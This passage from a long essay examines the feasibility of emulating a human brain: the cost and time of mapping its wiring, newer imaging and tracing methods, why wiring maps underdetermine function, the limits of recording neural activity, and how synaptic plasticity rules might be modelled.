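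- **Time:** at 150 million voxels a second, 8 × 10^12 seconds, or about 250,000 years on one microscope.

The assumed speed is the middle of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for the best electron microscopes, which have 91 beams. These machines can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts but average only 100 to 200 million once downtime and sample changes are included.

To finish in ten years, a project would need about 25,000 such microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a published figure of 30,000, which is within the range of 19,000 (at the fastest speed) to 38,000 (at the slowest). Only a handful of facilities now have several high-throughput microscopes of this kind. One advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to set up, so 30,000 would cost $15 billion to $300 billion, excluding running costs.

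These totals depend heavily on voxel size. Voxels 20 nanometres across would cut the number of voxels by a factor of eight and the time to about 32,000 microscope-years, but the thinnest axons would then be only two or three voxels wide. Imaging could also be faster, because the microscopes spend much of their time below their top speed. Zanichelli and colleagues think better engineering and automatic sample handling could make it at least ten times faster.

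Storing the data would be expensive but would probably not stop the project. One uncompressed scan would fill about 15% of the 16 zettabytes of digital storage that forecasters expected the world to have in 2025. Existing software can compress electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would shrink the scan to about 19 exabytes. The largest commercial data centres can already hold several exabytes each. If the imaging took a year, the microscopes would produce about 600 terabits a second before compression and 5 afterwards, compared with roughly 8,000 before filtering from the particle detectors at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

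### What a map would cost

The first complete map of a worm's wiring, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent maps of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. Schons calculates in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that the price would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a human map to cost a billion dollars. But Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and that, once the microscopes are paid for, each later one would cost tens of billions. The table shows what mapping a whole human brain would cost at each price per neuron.

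| Cost per neuron | Where the figure comes from | Cost for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | First worm map | $1,400 trillion |
| $1,000 | Proofreading alone, for rodents | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent maps of small animals | $8.6 trillion |
| $1.16 | Schons's estimate for a first human map | $100 billion |
| $0.01 | Target for a billion-dollar human map | About $1 billion |

Between the worm and the recent maps, the cost per neuron fell about 165-fold in some 38 years, halving roughly every five years. At that rate, it would fall from $100 to $1.16 in the late 2050s and reach one cent in the 2090s. This projection is based on only two data points, and its starting point is too low for humans, because $100 is the price for a fly or a young fish, whose neurons are much smaller. But recent progress has been much faster than the long-run average. Proofreading a fly neuron took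 11.2 hours in a 2018 project and 19 minutes in one reported in 2021.

Schons reached $100 billion by assuming that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading and multiplying the expected cost of a mouse map by 1,000. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's but about 2,400 times the volume. The amount of imaging depends on volume, so scaling by volume would more than double the estimate, although buying thousands of identical microscopes might bring their price down. The same essay puts the cost of a first complete human emulation, which would have to include a map, at tens of billions of dollars. These figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

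Electron microscopy at present prices would cost far more. Zanichelli and colleagues report that an advanced microscope costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run. At $1,000 an hour, 250,000 microscope-years would cost about $2.2 trillion. The case for an affordable human map therefore depends on methods that are new or still in development.

### Faster ways to image and trace

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that laboratories can image it with an ordinary light microscope instead of an electron microscope. An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish details much smaller than 200 nanometres. Laboratories therefore embed the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies and add water. The gel swells evenly in all directions and carries the cell's molecules with it, making synapses large enough to see.

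Tavakoli and colleagues used this method on mouse cortex in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025). They expanded about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of tissue to roughly 3,700 times its original volume. A standard microscope then imaged it in 6.5 hours, at 17 million voxels a second, in enough detail to follow individual axons and dendrites through densely packed tissue. At that pace, one microscope would need over 900,000 years to image a human brain, nearly four times as long as with the best electron microscopes. Expanded to the same degree, the brain would also become about 4.4 cubic metres of gel.

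But the equipment is far cheaper, and the speed depends on the microscope rather than the tissue preparation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that faster optics could match the speed of electron microscopy. Expansion also lets researchers label particular proteins in colour, which helps them tell types of synapse apart, while electron microscopes record only shades of grey. Nobody has tried expansion on anything close to the size of a human brain. Researchers would still have to prevent the gel from distorting the tissue and get consistent results between batches, and both problems get worse at the high expansions needed to see synapses.

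Faster imaging would not help much unless tracing also became cheaper. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, first generates many ways of joining fragments into neurons. A second model, trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, then checks whether each result has a plausible shape, based on features such as how its branches divide and curve. This model rejects many of the errors that a person would otherwise have to find. On high-quality electron microscope images, PATHFINDER let a person proofread 84 times as much tissue in a given time.

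That speedup could make proofreading a mouse brain affordable. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If this means an hour of human checking, as the 84-fold comparison suggests, the 500 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. At $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced work, that would cost about $74 million. A human brain would take about 18 billion hours and cost around $180 billion. Dividing the earlier 300 billion hours by 84 gives a smaller total of 3.6 billion hours, which is still 1.8 million working years. Even after this speedup, proofreading a human brain would need another improvement of about the same size to become a minor cost.

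Proofreading the traced neurons may well become much faster. Every neuron that people correct becomes training data for the next version of the software, and many experts told Schons they expect proofreading to be more or less solved in the near term. Tracing neurons means recognising patterns in images, with human-checked answers to learn from, and AI has improved quickly at such tasks. Sceptics about the timetable would therefore be unwise to rely on this step staying slow.

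E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers use viruses to deliver genes that cause each neuron to produce its own combination of marker proteins, which acts as a barcode. Staining the proteins in different colours would let software match two pieces of a neuron even if the slice between them were missing, so a single tracing error would no longer cut off everything beyond it.

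With 25 markers, each either present or absent, there are 2^25 possible barcodes, or about 33.5 million. Many neurons in a human brain would share a barcode, but this matters most when the neurons are connected. If each of 80 billion neurons connects to about 4,000 others, the expected number that share a barcode with a neuron they connect to is 80 billion × 4,000 ÷ 33.5 million, or just under 10 million. That is around one neuron in 8,000, which compares well with the error rates of current tracing software. The positions of the cells could resolve many of the doubtful cases.

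Getting the barcodes into the neurons is more difficult. One of the better viruses for this, injected into the bloodstream, reaches between 5% and 20% of brain cells, and a complete map would need nearly all of them. Neurons also have to make the marker proteins themselves, so the virus must reach them while they are alive. In its present form the method could not work on a brain donated after death, and a living volunteer would have to accept genetic changes throughout the brain. Barcodes therefore look much more promising for mice than for people.

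X-rays can penetrate thicker pieces of tissue, so less slicing is needed. An international collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain this way at about ten synchrotrons, which are large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to cover a human brain in a little over two years. But its voxels are 300 nanometres across, so each contains as much tissue as 27,000 voxels that are 10 nanometres across. This resolution shows where cells and long bundles of axons are, but doesn't show synapses. Researchers have imaged single synapses with X-rays, but only in small samples under special laboratory conditions. One theoretical proposal would combine the two approaches by expanding the tissue before X-raying it.

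### The mouse as a test

The mouse brain is the obvious place to test these methods on a large scale. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated in 2023 that a complete mouse map would require 20 electron microscopes running for about five years and would produce 500 petabytes of data. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and proofreading another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. The whole project could take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could reduce this to about five years and $100 million. If that is right, three years of technical progress have cut the expected cost by well over 90%, but no one has yet tested the estimate by mapping a whole mouse brain.

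Current projects are much smaller. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. The Harvard and Google researchers who mapped the human sample are working towards mapping a whole mouse brain with the agency's support. Neuroscience News' *Microscopic Brain Tissue Map Reveals Vast Neural Networks* says this would require about 1,000 times as much data as the human sample.

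The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue shows how long proofreading can take. It covers a piece of visual cortex 1.4 by 0.87 by 0.84 millimetres, according to *cortical mm3* on MICrONS Explorer, the website of the consortium that made it. By January 2025, people had proofread the axons of about 1,700 of its roughly 100,000 neurons. MICrONS Explorer's *Data Release notes for the Cubic Millimeter (MM^3) Dataset* describe the work as still under way, and the April 2025 release extended the axons of another 250 cells. Fruit fly researchers are well ahead. HHMI Janelia's *Release notes* record version 1.0 of a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system in June 2026.

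### Principle, money and time

No law of physics seems to prevent a complete map of the human brain's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues call mapping a mammal's brain "technically challenging but not fundamentally limited". They contrast it with recording the activity of a living brain, where light scatters in deep tissue and the animal has to survive the experiment. Mapping uses preserved tissue, which keeps for years, and the work divides easily among machines, so twice as many microscopes take roughly half the time. The researchers imagine a human project with thousands of microscopes working in parallel in buildings the size of semiconductor factories.

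This makes wiring one of the weaker reasons for thinking that a replica must be more than a few decades away. It is a good reason at the present level of effort, because nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain or offered to spend $100 billion on mapping a human one, but a crash programme could change that. Advanced AI could speed up the tracing more easily than the chemistry and the imaging.

Money would not remove every risk, however. Cutting a brain into billions of slices destroys it, so the work could not be repeated on the same brain, and a fault in the fixing or staining might only become visible years later. A single map also would not show which connections are typical of people and which are particular to that person. Even genetically identical worms differ in about 40% of their connections between neurons, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for human cortex.

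The project's planners would also have to decide in advance how much of the tissue's chemistry to record along with its wiring. If they later learned that a replica needed the positions of a hundred different proteins they had not recorded, they would have to start again with another brain.

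## Why a wiring map does not tell how a brain behaves

Even a perfect map of a human brain's wiring would show only which neurons connect and where. A replica would also need to reproduce how strongly the neurons act on one another and what makes each of them fire. Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's 300 or so neurons since 1986, but they still cannot reliably predict from it how the other neurons will respond when one becomes active.

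### What the map leaves out

Electron microscope images miss chemistry such as the receptor molecules in the receiving cell's membrane, which affect a synapse's strength, and the ion channels that help determine when a neuron fires and how fast it responds. According to the magazine Asterisk, firing thresholds change as an animal learns, so even a correct measurement can go out of date. For decades, biologists could measure such properties only by patch clamping, placing an electrode on each neuron, and could do this for only about three neurons at once.

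A map may not even show whether a connection excites or inhibits. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* that many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters. In the worm, the neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also signals with a peptide, a small protein. Peptides, like other neuromodulators, can also carry signals between neurons that have no wired connection.

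Modellers fill these gaps with assumptions. According to the review *Connectomes*, they typically infer whether a connection excites or inhibits from the transmitter each neuron probably uses, and estimate its strength from the number of synapses. Mistakes about the transmitter carry over into the simulation, and doubling the number of synapses probably does not exactly double the effect. Philip Shiu's model of the fruit fly's brain relies on such simplifying assumptions.

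### Different parameters, same behaviour

Adjusting the missing parameters until the model behaves like the brain would not show that their values are right, because several different sets of parameters can fit the same data equally well. This problem is called underdetermination.

Suppose a circuit has only two neurons, A and B, and A excites B. A researcher knows the wiring but can record only B. A fires at a rate of g × s, where s is the strength of a stimulus and g is A's sensitivity to it. B fires at w times A's rate, minus 10, where w is the strength of the synapse and 10 is B's threshold. B's rate is therefore g × w × s − 10, or zero if that is negative. Because g and w affect this rate only through their product, recording B would never reveal the two numbers separately, however many stimuli the researcher tried.

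The table compares two circuits in which g × w is 6, with a stimulus of strength 4. In the last two rows, a neuromodulator has lowered A's firing rate by 3 spikes a second.

| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of A (g) | 1 | 6 |
| Strength of synapse (w) | 6 | 1 |
| A's firing rate | 4 | 24 |
| B's firing rate | 14 | 14 |
| A's rate with the neuromodulator | 1 | 21 |
| B's rate with the neuromodulator | 0 (silent) | 11 |

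A model with the wrong pair of numbers would pass every test until the chemistry changed, and then fail badly. Recording A once would have shown which pair was right.

Averaging the two circuits does not help either. The average has g and w both equal to 3.5, so their product is 12.25 and B would fire at 39 spikes a second instead of 14. A generic replica built by averaging measurements from many people could have the same problem, because each brain may have a combination of values that works while the average of those values does not.

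Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed how common this problem can be in a realistic circuit. They modeled a small group of lobster neurons that produces a repeating three-phase rhythm. The model had three cells, each with five or six versions, and seven synapses, each with five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

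A model counted as behaving like a lobster if 15 measurements of its rhythm, such as the length of each cycle and the gaps between bursts of firing, all fell within two standard deviations of the average for 99 real lobsters. Of the models tested, 452,516 (2.2%) passed. Among those, six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested, including zero. Even among models that matched one another to within 10% on every measurement, most synapses varied across the whole range.

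If many combinations work, a copy of a brain may not need exactly the right value for every synapse. But nearly 98% of the combinations failed in a circuit of only three cells, so choosing plausible values at random would probably not produce a working brain. Models that produce the same rhythm might also respond differently to a drug or a change in the animal's state.

Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that fewer models might pass if they had to work under a variety of neuromodulators. Their model cells also had no shape, and one model cell stood in for several real neurons. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. Measurements in living animals do provide some support, because the density of ion channels in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between animals. *Compensation for Variable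 Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) cites both experiments and theory suggesting that neurons adjust their channels and synapses to keep their activity near a target level. If so, natural variation between individuals would look much like the variation among the successful models.

### Testing the worm's wiring diagram

Randi and colleagues compared a complete wiring diagram with how signals travel in a living animal. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron and watched the others, for up to 40 minutes per worm. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second in 1,310 of those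 pairs, or 6%.

They then built a model from the wiring diagram, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to decide whether it excites or inhibits. Its predictions were somewhat informative, since pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more than the rest. But overall, the model scored below zero on the usual scale, where 1 is a perfect fit, so guessing the same average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Many pairs that the map shows as directly connected had no detectable effect on each other, and some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response.

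Wrong guesses about the strengths and signs of the connections might have caused part of the problem, so the team used a computer to find the values that best fitted the measurements. This process could change any existing connection but not add new ones. The fit improved but remained poor, which suggested that some signals were travelling outside the wiring.

To test this, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot release peptides and certain other chemicals normally. The wiring diagram predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, though still not well. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet in normal worms it strongly affected three types of neuron, contrary to the model's prediction. In the mutants these responses were weak or absent. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate entirely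 outside the wiring, some of them in less than a second.

This result may not apply directly to people. Peptides spread by diffusion, which works best over short distances, and Randi and colleagues suggest that peptide signals may be slower or weaker in larger brains. The worms were immobilised during the experiment, and the genetic changes had made them much less active than normal worms. The model also relied on assumed values for how quickly neurons respond, and wrong values would have made the wiring look less informative than it is. Even so, the worm has the best-studied wiring of any animal, and direct measurements of how its neurons affect one another predicted its spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

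### Where wiring was nearly enough

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence against this view. It describes a model of the fruit fly's visual circuits that detect movement, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The researchers took the connections from electron microscope maps but had no recordings of activity to fit. Instead, they used deep learning, the method behind modern AI, to adjust the model's unknown parameters until it could estimate how things were moving in video clips.

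The model had only 734 adjustable parameters. The fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, once for each facet of the eye, and the researchers assumed that neurons of the same type behave identically. The model therefore needed only two parameters for each type of neuron and one for each kind of connection between types. Without the wiring map, the researchers would have had to estimate well over a million parameters.

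Lappalainen and colleagues compared the model's behaviour with results from 26 earlier studies. Some of the fly's visual neurons respond more when light gets brighter, and others when it gets dimmer. Experiments had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the typical prediction from the ten best versions of the model was right for all 32. As in the fly, the best-known motion-detecting neurons also detected motion in the model, and the cells feeding them did not.

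This is the best evidence that a connectome can reveal a great deal about function, but the model used more than wiring. The researchers used studies of transmitters and receptors to work out which connections excite and which inhibit, and the model needed this information to predict the light and dark preferences correctly. It also needed detailed cell types. When the researchers lumped all the neurons into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed groups, the predictions were about as poor as with random parameters.

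The model was also still underdetermined. The team trained it 50 times from different starting points and got different solutions. In one group, a certain neuron responded to upward movement, as it does in real flies. In another group it responded to downward movement, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the correct group and 5.316 for the reversed group, a difference of less than half a percent. However, knowing the real neuron's preferred direction was enough to identify the solutions that also got two of its input neurons right. A few well-chosen recordings can therefore rule out many wrong models.

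The method would be much harder to use on a human brain. Biologists already knew what the fly's motion circuit does, but for much of the human cortex, nobody can state the task precisely enough to train a model on it. Human cortex is also far less regular, so using a single number to represent hundreds of connections would be riskier. Training on a task finds parameters that perform it, not necessarily those of a particular person. The method might help build a generic replica, but it could not recover a memory stored in the strengths of one person's synapses.

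Lappalainen and colleagues also used artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits to test when wiring best predicts activity. They copied each network's connections, but not their strengths, and trained the copy on the same task. When neurons connected to 10% of their possible partners, activity in the copy had a correlation of 0.85 with activity in the original. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38. The human brain seems to be a favourable case, since each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. When they also gave the copy rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. Even a rough way to estimate a synapse's strength from its appearance could therefore be very useful.

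### How many neurons someone would need to record

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a conference abstract, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) investigated how much neural activity must be recorded, in addition to mapping the wiring, to predict the activity of the whole network. They used pairs of artificial networks. One network, the teacher, stood in for a brain. The other, the student, had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how sharply each responds to input. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from the larva's movement circuits and one from the adult circuit that tracks head direction.

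Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance, but the predictions failed without the wiring. The number of neurons needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the network's size. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing. For example, many neurons may help track the direction of the head, but their combined activity mostly follows a single angle, so recording a few of them reveals a lot about the others.

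If this holds for real brains, nobody would need to record all 86 billion human neurons, which would weaken one of the sceptics' main arguments. But accuracy "well above chance" may still fall far short of what a replica needs. A person sees, speaks, plans and remembers, so activity across the whole brain probably has many more dimensions than activity in a circuit with one job, and the recordings would have to cover many situations to reveal them. The student also had a complete and correct map of its teacher, while Randi and colleagues' results suggest that a map of a real brain would lack some of the channels through which neurons influence one another.

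### What anyone can record today

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail, according to the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. The closest attempts use calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when calcium flows into them during activity. The table gives the survey's figures for the largest recordings, all from calcium imaging except the human one, which comes from electrodes.

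| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Approximate share of neurons | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 150 | 50% | About 2 images a second |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80,000 | 80% | Usually 1 to 30 images a second |
| Mouse | Up to 1 million | 1% | 2 images a second |
| Human | About 100 | 0.0000001% | Single spikes |

Calcium signals change more slowly than neurons spike, so calcium imaging often blurs several spikes together or misses them. Researchers can detect individual spikes with voltage-sensitive dyes, but so far only for a few hundred neurons in the mouse cortex. Recordings usually last minutes or hours, and the animal often has its head clamped in place, which limits what it can do during the recording.

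Depth is the bigger problem in mammals because brain tissue scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues say that imaging of single cells works to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, while Asterisk puts the current limit at about 0.75 millimetres. Either depth is enough for a worm or a young fish, but a human brain is about 93 millimetres high and 140 millimetres wide. Researchers are testing chemicals that make living tissue more transparent, but Zanichelli and colleagues still consider imaging a whole mouse brain at single-cell detail physically infeasible.

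In people, calcium imaging would also require genetic changes to the brain, so researchers rely on electrodes. In one study, surgeons inserted fine silicon probes into the brains of eight patients during operations. The probes recorded 596 neurons in total, up to about 100 at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. The brain moved with each heartbeat and breath, which made single cells harder to track. Implants can stay in place for years but cover no more of the brain. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes.

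Recording every neuron in a human brain would take about 860 million probes at 100 neurons per probe, and the probes would destroy much of the tissue. Stimulating each neuron in turn, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm, would take about 82,000 years at one neuron every 30 seconds. Functional MRI covers the whole brain from outside the skull, but it averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons and measures slow changes in blood flow instead of spikes.

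For these reasons, Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of a human brain at the level of single neurons to remain "permanently out of reach". They argue that the trade-off between detail and coverage seems to be fundamental, and that current or near-future technology could not overcome the physical barriers even without regulatory or ethical obstacles. They speculate that "neural dust", tiny wireless sensors scattered through the brain, might be an exception in the mouse. "Permanently" goes further than their evidence, which covers only existing and foreseeable methods. But the sceptical case requires only the weaker claim that nobody will record a whole human brain at this level of detail by about 2060, and nothing now in development seems likely to make that possible.

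### Copying a person who is still alive

Some researchers want to model a living person's brain and keep the model up to date, which they call a digital twin. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick proposes a scale for judging such models. The university's *How close are we to building a digital copy* calls it the "measurement-defined emulation scale". It rates how faithful a digital twin can be by the measurements behind it, rather than by how many neurons it simulates. The scale considers how detailed the measurements are, how much of the brain they cover, and whether they can be repeated as the brain changes.

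The scale helps check claims about large simulations. A model with 86 billion neurons contains little information about any particular brain if its makers chose most of the parameters from averages. The three requirements also conflict, because mapping every synapse destroys the brain, while researchers can scan a living brain repeatedly but only coarsely.

Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest combining several imperfect methods: electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI of the person's whole brain. The result might help doctors predict how a disease will develop or how a patient will respond to treatment. It would not meet the minimum standard for an emulation given earlier, because statistics would replace most of the wiring as well as most of the parameters.

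### Learning to read function from structure

Zanichelli and colleagues plan to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals, partly to get around the recording problem. A computer could learn from enough of these data how a neuron's appearance and chemistry relate to its behaviour. If this worked, researchers could estimate the parameters of a human brain from preserved tissue, without having to record the living brain in full.

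Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, describe how this might begin in the worm. They say that existing data are too sparse and come from different animals, so nobody can match one worm's molecules to its own wiring and activity. They would stimulate neurons one at a time in a living worm, then expand its body in a gel and map its molecules and connections. They would also test the finished model on changes that were not used to build it. For example, they could remove an ion channel from the model and compare the result with a worm genetically edited to lack the same channel. Such a test would expose many of the wrong solutions that fit ordinary behaviour, just as the neuromodulator revealed the difference between the two circuits in the example.

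This plan is reasonable for several reasons. Neurons obey the same physics in every animal, and a given ion channel should have similar effects wherever it occurs. The digit-recognition experiment suggests that even rough estimates of synapse strength could help a lot. Researchers can also practise on a mammal, because the MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 of a mouse's neurons over almost 20 hours before it mapped a cubic millimetre of the animal's cortex. And surgeons sometimes remove living human brain tissue, which laboratories can keep alive in slices long enough to measure single neurons with electrodes. Researchers could use these cells to check whether rules learned from animals hold for people.

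But the worm may be a poor guide to the human brain, because only a few of its neurons are thought to fire spikes and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside the wiring. Larval zebrafish are a better match because they are vertebrates and their neurons spike, but they have only about 100,000 neurons and are just days old. The most important differences may be in cell types that small animals lack, such as the large pyramidal neurons of the human cortex. Slices of human brain tissue would help researchers study single cells but could not show how distant regions work together, because surgery cuts the long connections.

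The molecular maps are also far behind the wiring maps. Expansion microscopy can now show about 20 proteins in the same piece of tissue, but nobody has done this for a whole mouse brain. The mouse brain contains 500 to 850 peptides, about half of them classical signalling molecules, and biologists can watch only a handful of these at work in a living animal. Nobody knows which molecules a scan must record to predict how a synapse behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest finding out by measuring synapses in living mice and then mapping the receptors in the same cells.

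A replica of a specific person's brain would need much more accurate predictions than a replica of a generic human brain. Small errors might cancel out in a circuit that keeps a steady rhythm, as the range of working lobster models suggests, but not necessarily in a memory that depends on which synapses are strong. A model could behave like a healthy person while remembering the wrong things.

The missing parameters are a better reason than the wiring to expect a long wait, because money can buy more microscopes but cannot guarantee that structure reliably predicts function at a level of detail anyone can scan. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider inferring function from structure an unsolved problem, even in small animals. The sceptical case would be much weaker if someone trained a model on one group of mice and then used it to predict, from preserved tissue alone, how a different mouse's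 neurons had responded while it was alive.

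## Copying a brain that keeps learning

A scan records a brain at a single moment, but a living brain keeps changing. Even a complete map of its connections, with the exact strength of every synapse, would be only a starting point. For the copy to keep running as a brain would, its builders would also need to know the rules by which its synapses and neurons change.

### What a replica with fixed synapses could do

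Most brain models leave out the rules by which synapses change with experience. Philip Shiu's model of the fruit fly's brain keeps every synapse at a fixed strength. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) connects a fly's brain and nerve cord to a simulated body, but it too uses the wiring as mapped, without training.

A replica with fixed synapses can still respond quickly, because signals cross a brain in a fraction of a second and synapses undergo little permanent change in that time. A human replica of this kind might therefore answer a question sensibly, but it would keep no lasting memory of it.

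People with severe amnesia also forget conversations within minutes, yet they can behave sensibly for years. They can still learn physical skills, though, and their neurons probably still adjust themselves to keep their activity steady, as lobster neurons seem to. A replica that could not make these adjustments would have no way to correct small errors in its parameters, and its activity might gradually die away or spread out of control, as in a seizure. Nobody has a human model good enough to test how long this would take, but the replica seems much more likely to behave plausibly for minutes than for weeks.

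The table shows the main kinds of change by how long they last. The longer-lasting ones involve long-term potentiation (LTP), a persistent increase in a synapse's strength. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) describes the phases of LTP.

| How long it lasts | What changes | What a brain without it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | All activity |
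| Up to a few seconds | How much transmitter a synapse releases after recent use | Some sensitivity to rhythm and repetition |
| Up to a few hours | Early LTP, which uses proteins already in the cell | Memory of a recent conversation |
| Days | LTP that needs new proteins | Memory of yesterday |
| Weeks or longer | LTP that also needs the cell to switch on genes; growth and loss of synapses | Lasting memories and skills |

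A model with fixed synapses covers the first row and sometimes the second. Even the field's main survey has little on the other rows. Zanichelli and colleagues describe its coverage of plasticity as "only a glimpse".

The slower changes involve more of the cell's machinery. Neurons can make proteins beside a synapse, which helps explain how a cell can alter one connection among thousands. Oswald Steward and three other scientists shared the 2026 Kavli Prize in Neuroscience for establishing this, according to IBM's *The discovery that changed how scientists think about memory*. Synapses also affect one another. If strong stimulation of one synapse makes a cell produce new proteins, a weakly stimulated synapse on the same cell can capture some of them, which makes its change last much longer. The two stimulations can be hours apart. An update rule based only on the two neurons at a synapse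 would leave out this interaction.

### One rule for one synapse

The best-known update rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). If the sending neuron fires just before the receiving neuron, the synapse between them gets stronger. If it fires just after, the synapse gets weaker. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike. The standard formula for the change in strength, Δw, has two cases:

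- **Δt positive:** Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊)
- **Δt negative:** Δw = −A₋ × e^(Δt/τ₋)

A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes in each direction. τ₊ and τ₋ determine how quickly the effect fades as the spikes get further apart.

*Synaptopodin is required for long-term depression at Schaffer collateral-CA1 synapses* reports measurements from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. After 100 pairings at a Δt of 10 milliseconds, synapses were 39% stronger. If τ₊ is 20 milliseconds, e^(−10/20) is about 0.61, so A₊ is 39 ÷ 0.61, or about 64%. The formula then predicts a gain of about 24% when the spikes are 20 milliseconds apart.

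The formula fits weakening less well. At −25 milliseconds the synapses lost 28% of their strength. If τ₋ is also 20 milliseconds, A₋ is about 98%, and the formula predicts a loss of about 59% at −10 milliseconds. But these synapses usually weaken most at around −25 milliseconds, so the real curve has a different shape.

The rule also depends on the cell's chemistry. In animals that lacked a single protein, synaptopodin, the pairing that normally strengthens a synapse by 39% weakened it by 17%. The pairing that normally weakens a synapse had almost no effect.

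### Why a rule from a dish may fail in a brain

Researchers have worked out most STDP rules in slices of young rodents' brains kept alive in a dish. *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Inglebert and Debanne, 2021) points out that the fluid in the dish usually contains two to three times as much calcium as the fluid in a living brain. This difference matters because calcium flowing into the receiving neuron triggers the change in the synapse.

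At 3 millimoles of calcium per litre, a typical level in these experiments, hippocampal synapses followed the classic spike-timing rule. At 1.8, they weakened regardless of which neuron fired first, and at 1.3 they did not change. The natural level in young rodents is between 1.3 and 1.8. The classic rule returned at natural levels when experimenters paired the two neurons' spikes 5 to 10 times a second instead of about once every three seconds, or made the receiving neuron fire three or four times in each pairing.

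Neocortex may behave similarly. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* describes a computer model in which synapses at a natural calcium level strengthened only when the neurons fired at least 30 times a second. According to the paper, there were no known experiments on plasticity in neocortex under these conditions when it was published.

Besides calcium, dopamine also affects the result and can turn weakening into strengthening at some hippocampal synapses. Age matters too. In the sensory cortex of adult rats, pairing rarely strengthened synapses, and the weakening it caused faded within 5 to 10 minutes. Those results probably don't reflect normal learning well, because most experiments of this kind use anaesthetised animals, in which neuromodulators are much less active.

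A slightly wrong learning rule could do a lot of damage in a replica because neurons often fire close together by chance. Two unrelated neurons that each fire once a second on average will fire within 20 milliseconds of each other about 0.04 times a second, or 100 times in 42 minutes. Experimenters use that many pairings to change a synapse's strength by a third. About half of the chance pairings would strengthen the synapse and half would weaken it, but the two effects would cancel only if the rule balanced them correctly. With the values calculated above, weakening would outweigh strengthening, and a replica that applied the rule to every pair of spikes could, within hours, lose much of what its synapses stored.

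### A simulated fly that learns

Someone can add a plausible rule to a wiring map and get a model that learns. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, did this with a model of the fruit fly's whole brain. Only 18,674 connections could change, all of them in the mushroom body, where flies store memories of odours. When an odour arrived together with dopamine, which signals punishment, each of these connections to the neurons that promote approach lost strength according to the rule

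loss = η × e × d × w₀

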